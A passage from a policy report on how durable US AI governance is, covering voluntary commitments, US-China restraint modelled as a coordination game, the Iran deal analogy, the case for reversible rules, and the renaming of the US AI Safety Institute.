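Companies can also prepare for stricter rules before they exist. The law firm WilmerHale's client note *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises AI companies to review their past dealings with government before the new Congress asks about them. It also advises them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. If companies follow this advice, promises like those in the White House accord could become rarer or vaguer.

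Rivals must also consider how long American restraint will last. In the coordination game based on RAND's model, with a shared cost of 3, holding back is the better choice only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If American restraint has a 25% chance of ending each year, it has a 75% chance of lasting one year and a 56% chance of lasting two. Beijing could sensibly match a one-year pause but not a two-year one, even if it believed the current president was sincere.

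After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, Iran stayed within the deal's limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. When talks on reviving the deal began in 2021, Iranian negotiators wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave again, which Biden had no power to give. The US-China dialogue on AI has the same weakness, since it depends on two leaders and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

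### The case for reversibility

A government that can reverse a policy can correct its mistakes. The letter that took two Anthropic models off the world market did less harm because the Commerce Department withdrew it within three weeks, and the EU's delay to its high-risk rules gave officials time to finish missing standards. The United States once banned alcohol by constitutional amendment, one of the hardest kinds of policy to reverse, and took 13 years to repeal the ban. If nobody yet knows which AI rules work, making them permanent could do harm too.

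Practice can also change less than policy does. Obama's 2015 plan to cut carbon emissions from power stations never took effect, because the Supreme Court suspended it and Trump's administration repealed it. Power companies still reached its 2030 target, a cut of about a third from 2005 levels, by around 2019, mainly because of cheap gas and renewable energy. The announcement and the repeal therefore both mattered less than they seemed to at the time.

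In AI, the best example is the testing centre that began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). After Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists six duties in almost the same words as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre still tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

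Observers interpreted the first renaming in opposite ways. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the centre's continuing focus on security and model evaluation, while Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. The centre's list of duties supports the first interpretation better on testing and the second better on diplomacy, since the centre now also has to resist foreign regulation. Neither interpretation establishes how much testing the centre does. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how recent changes in leadership and staff have affected the centre's capacity and independence. The number of models it tests each year, and how early it gets them, would be better evidence of this than its name.
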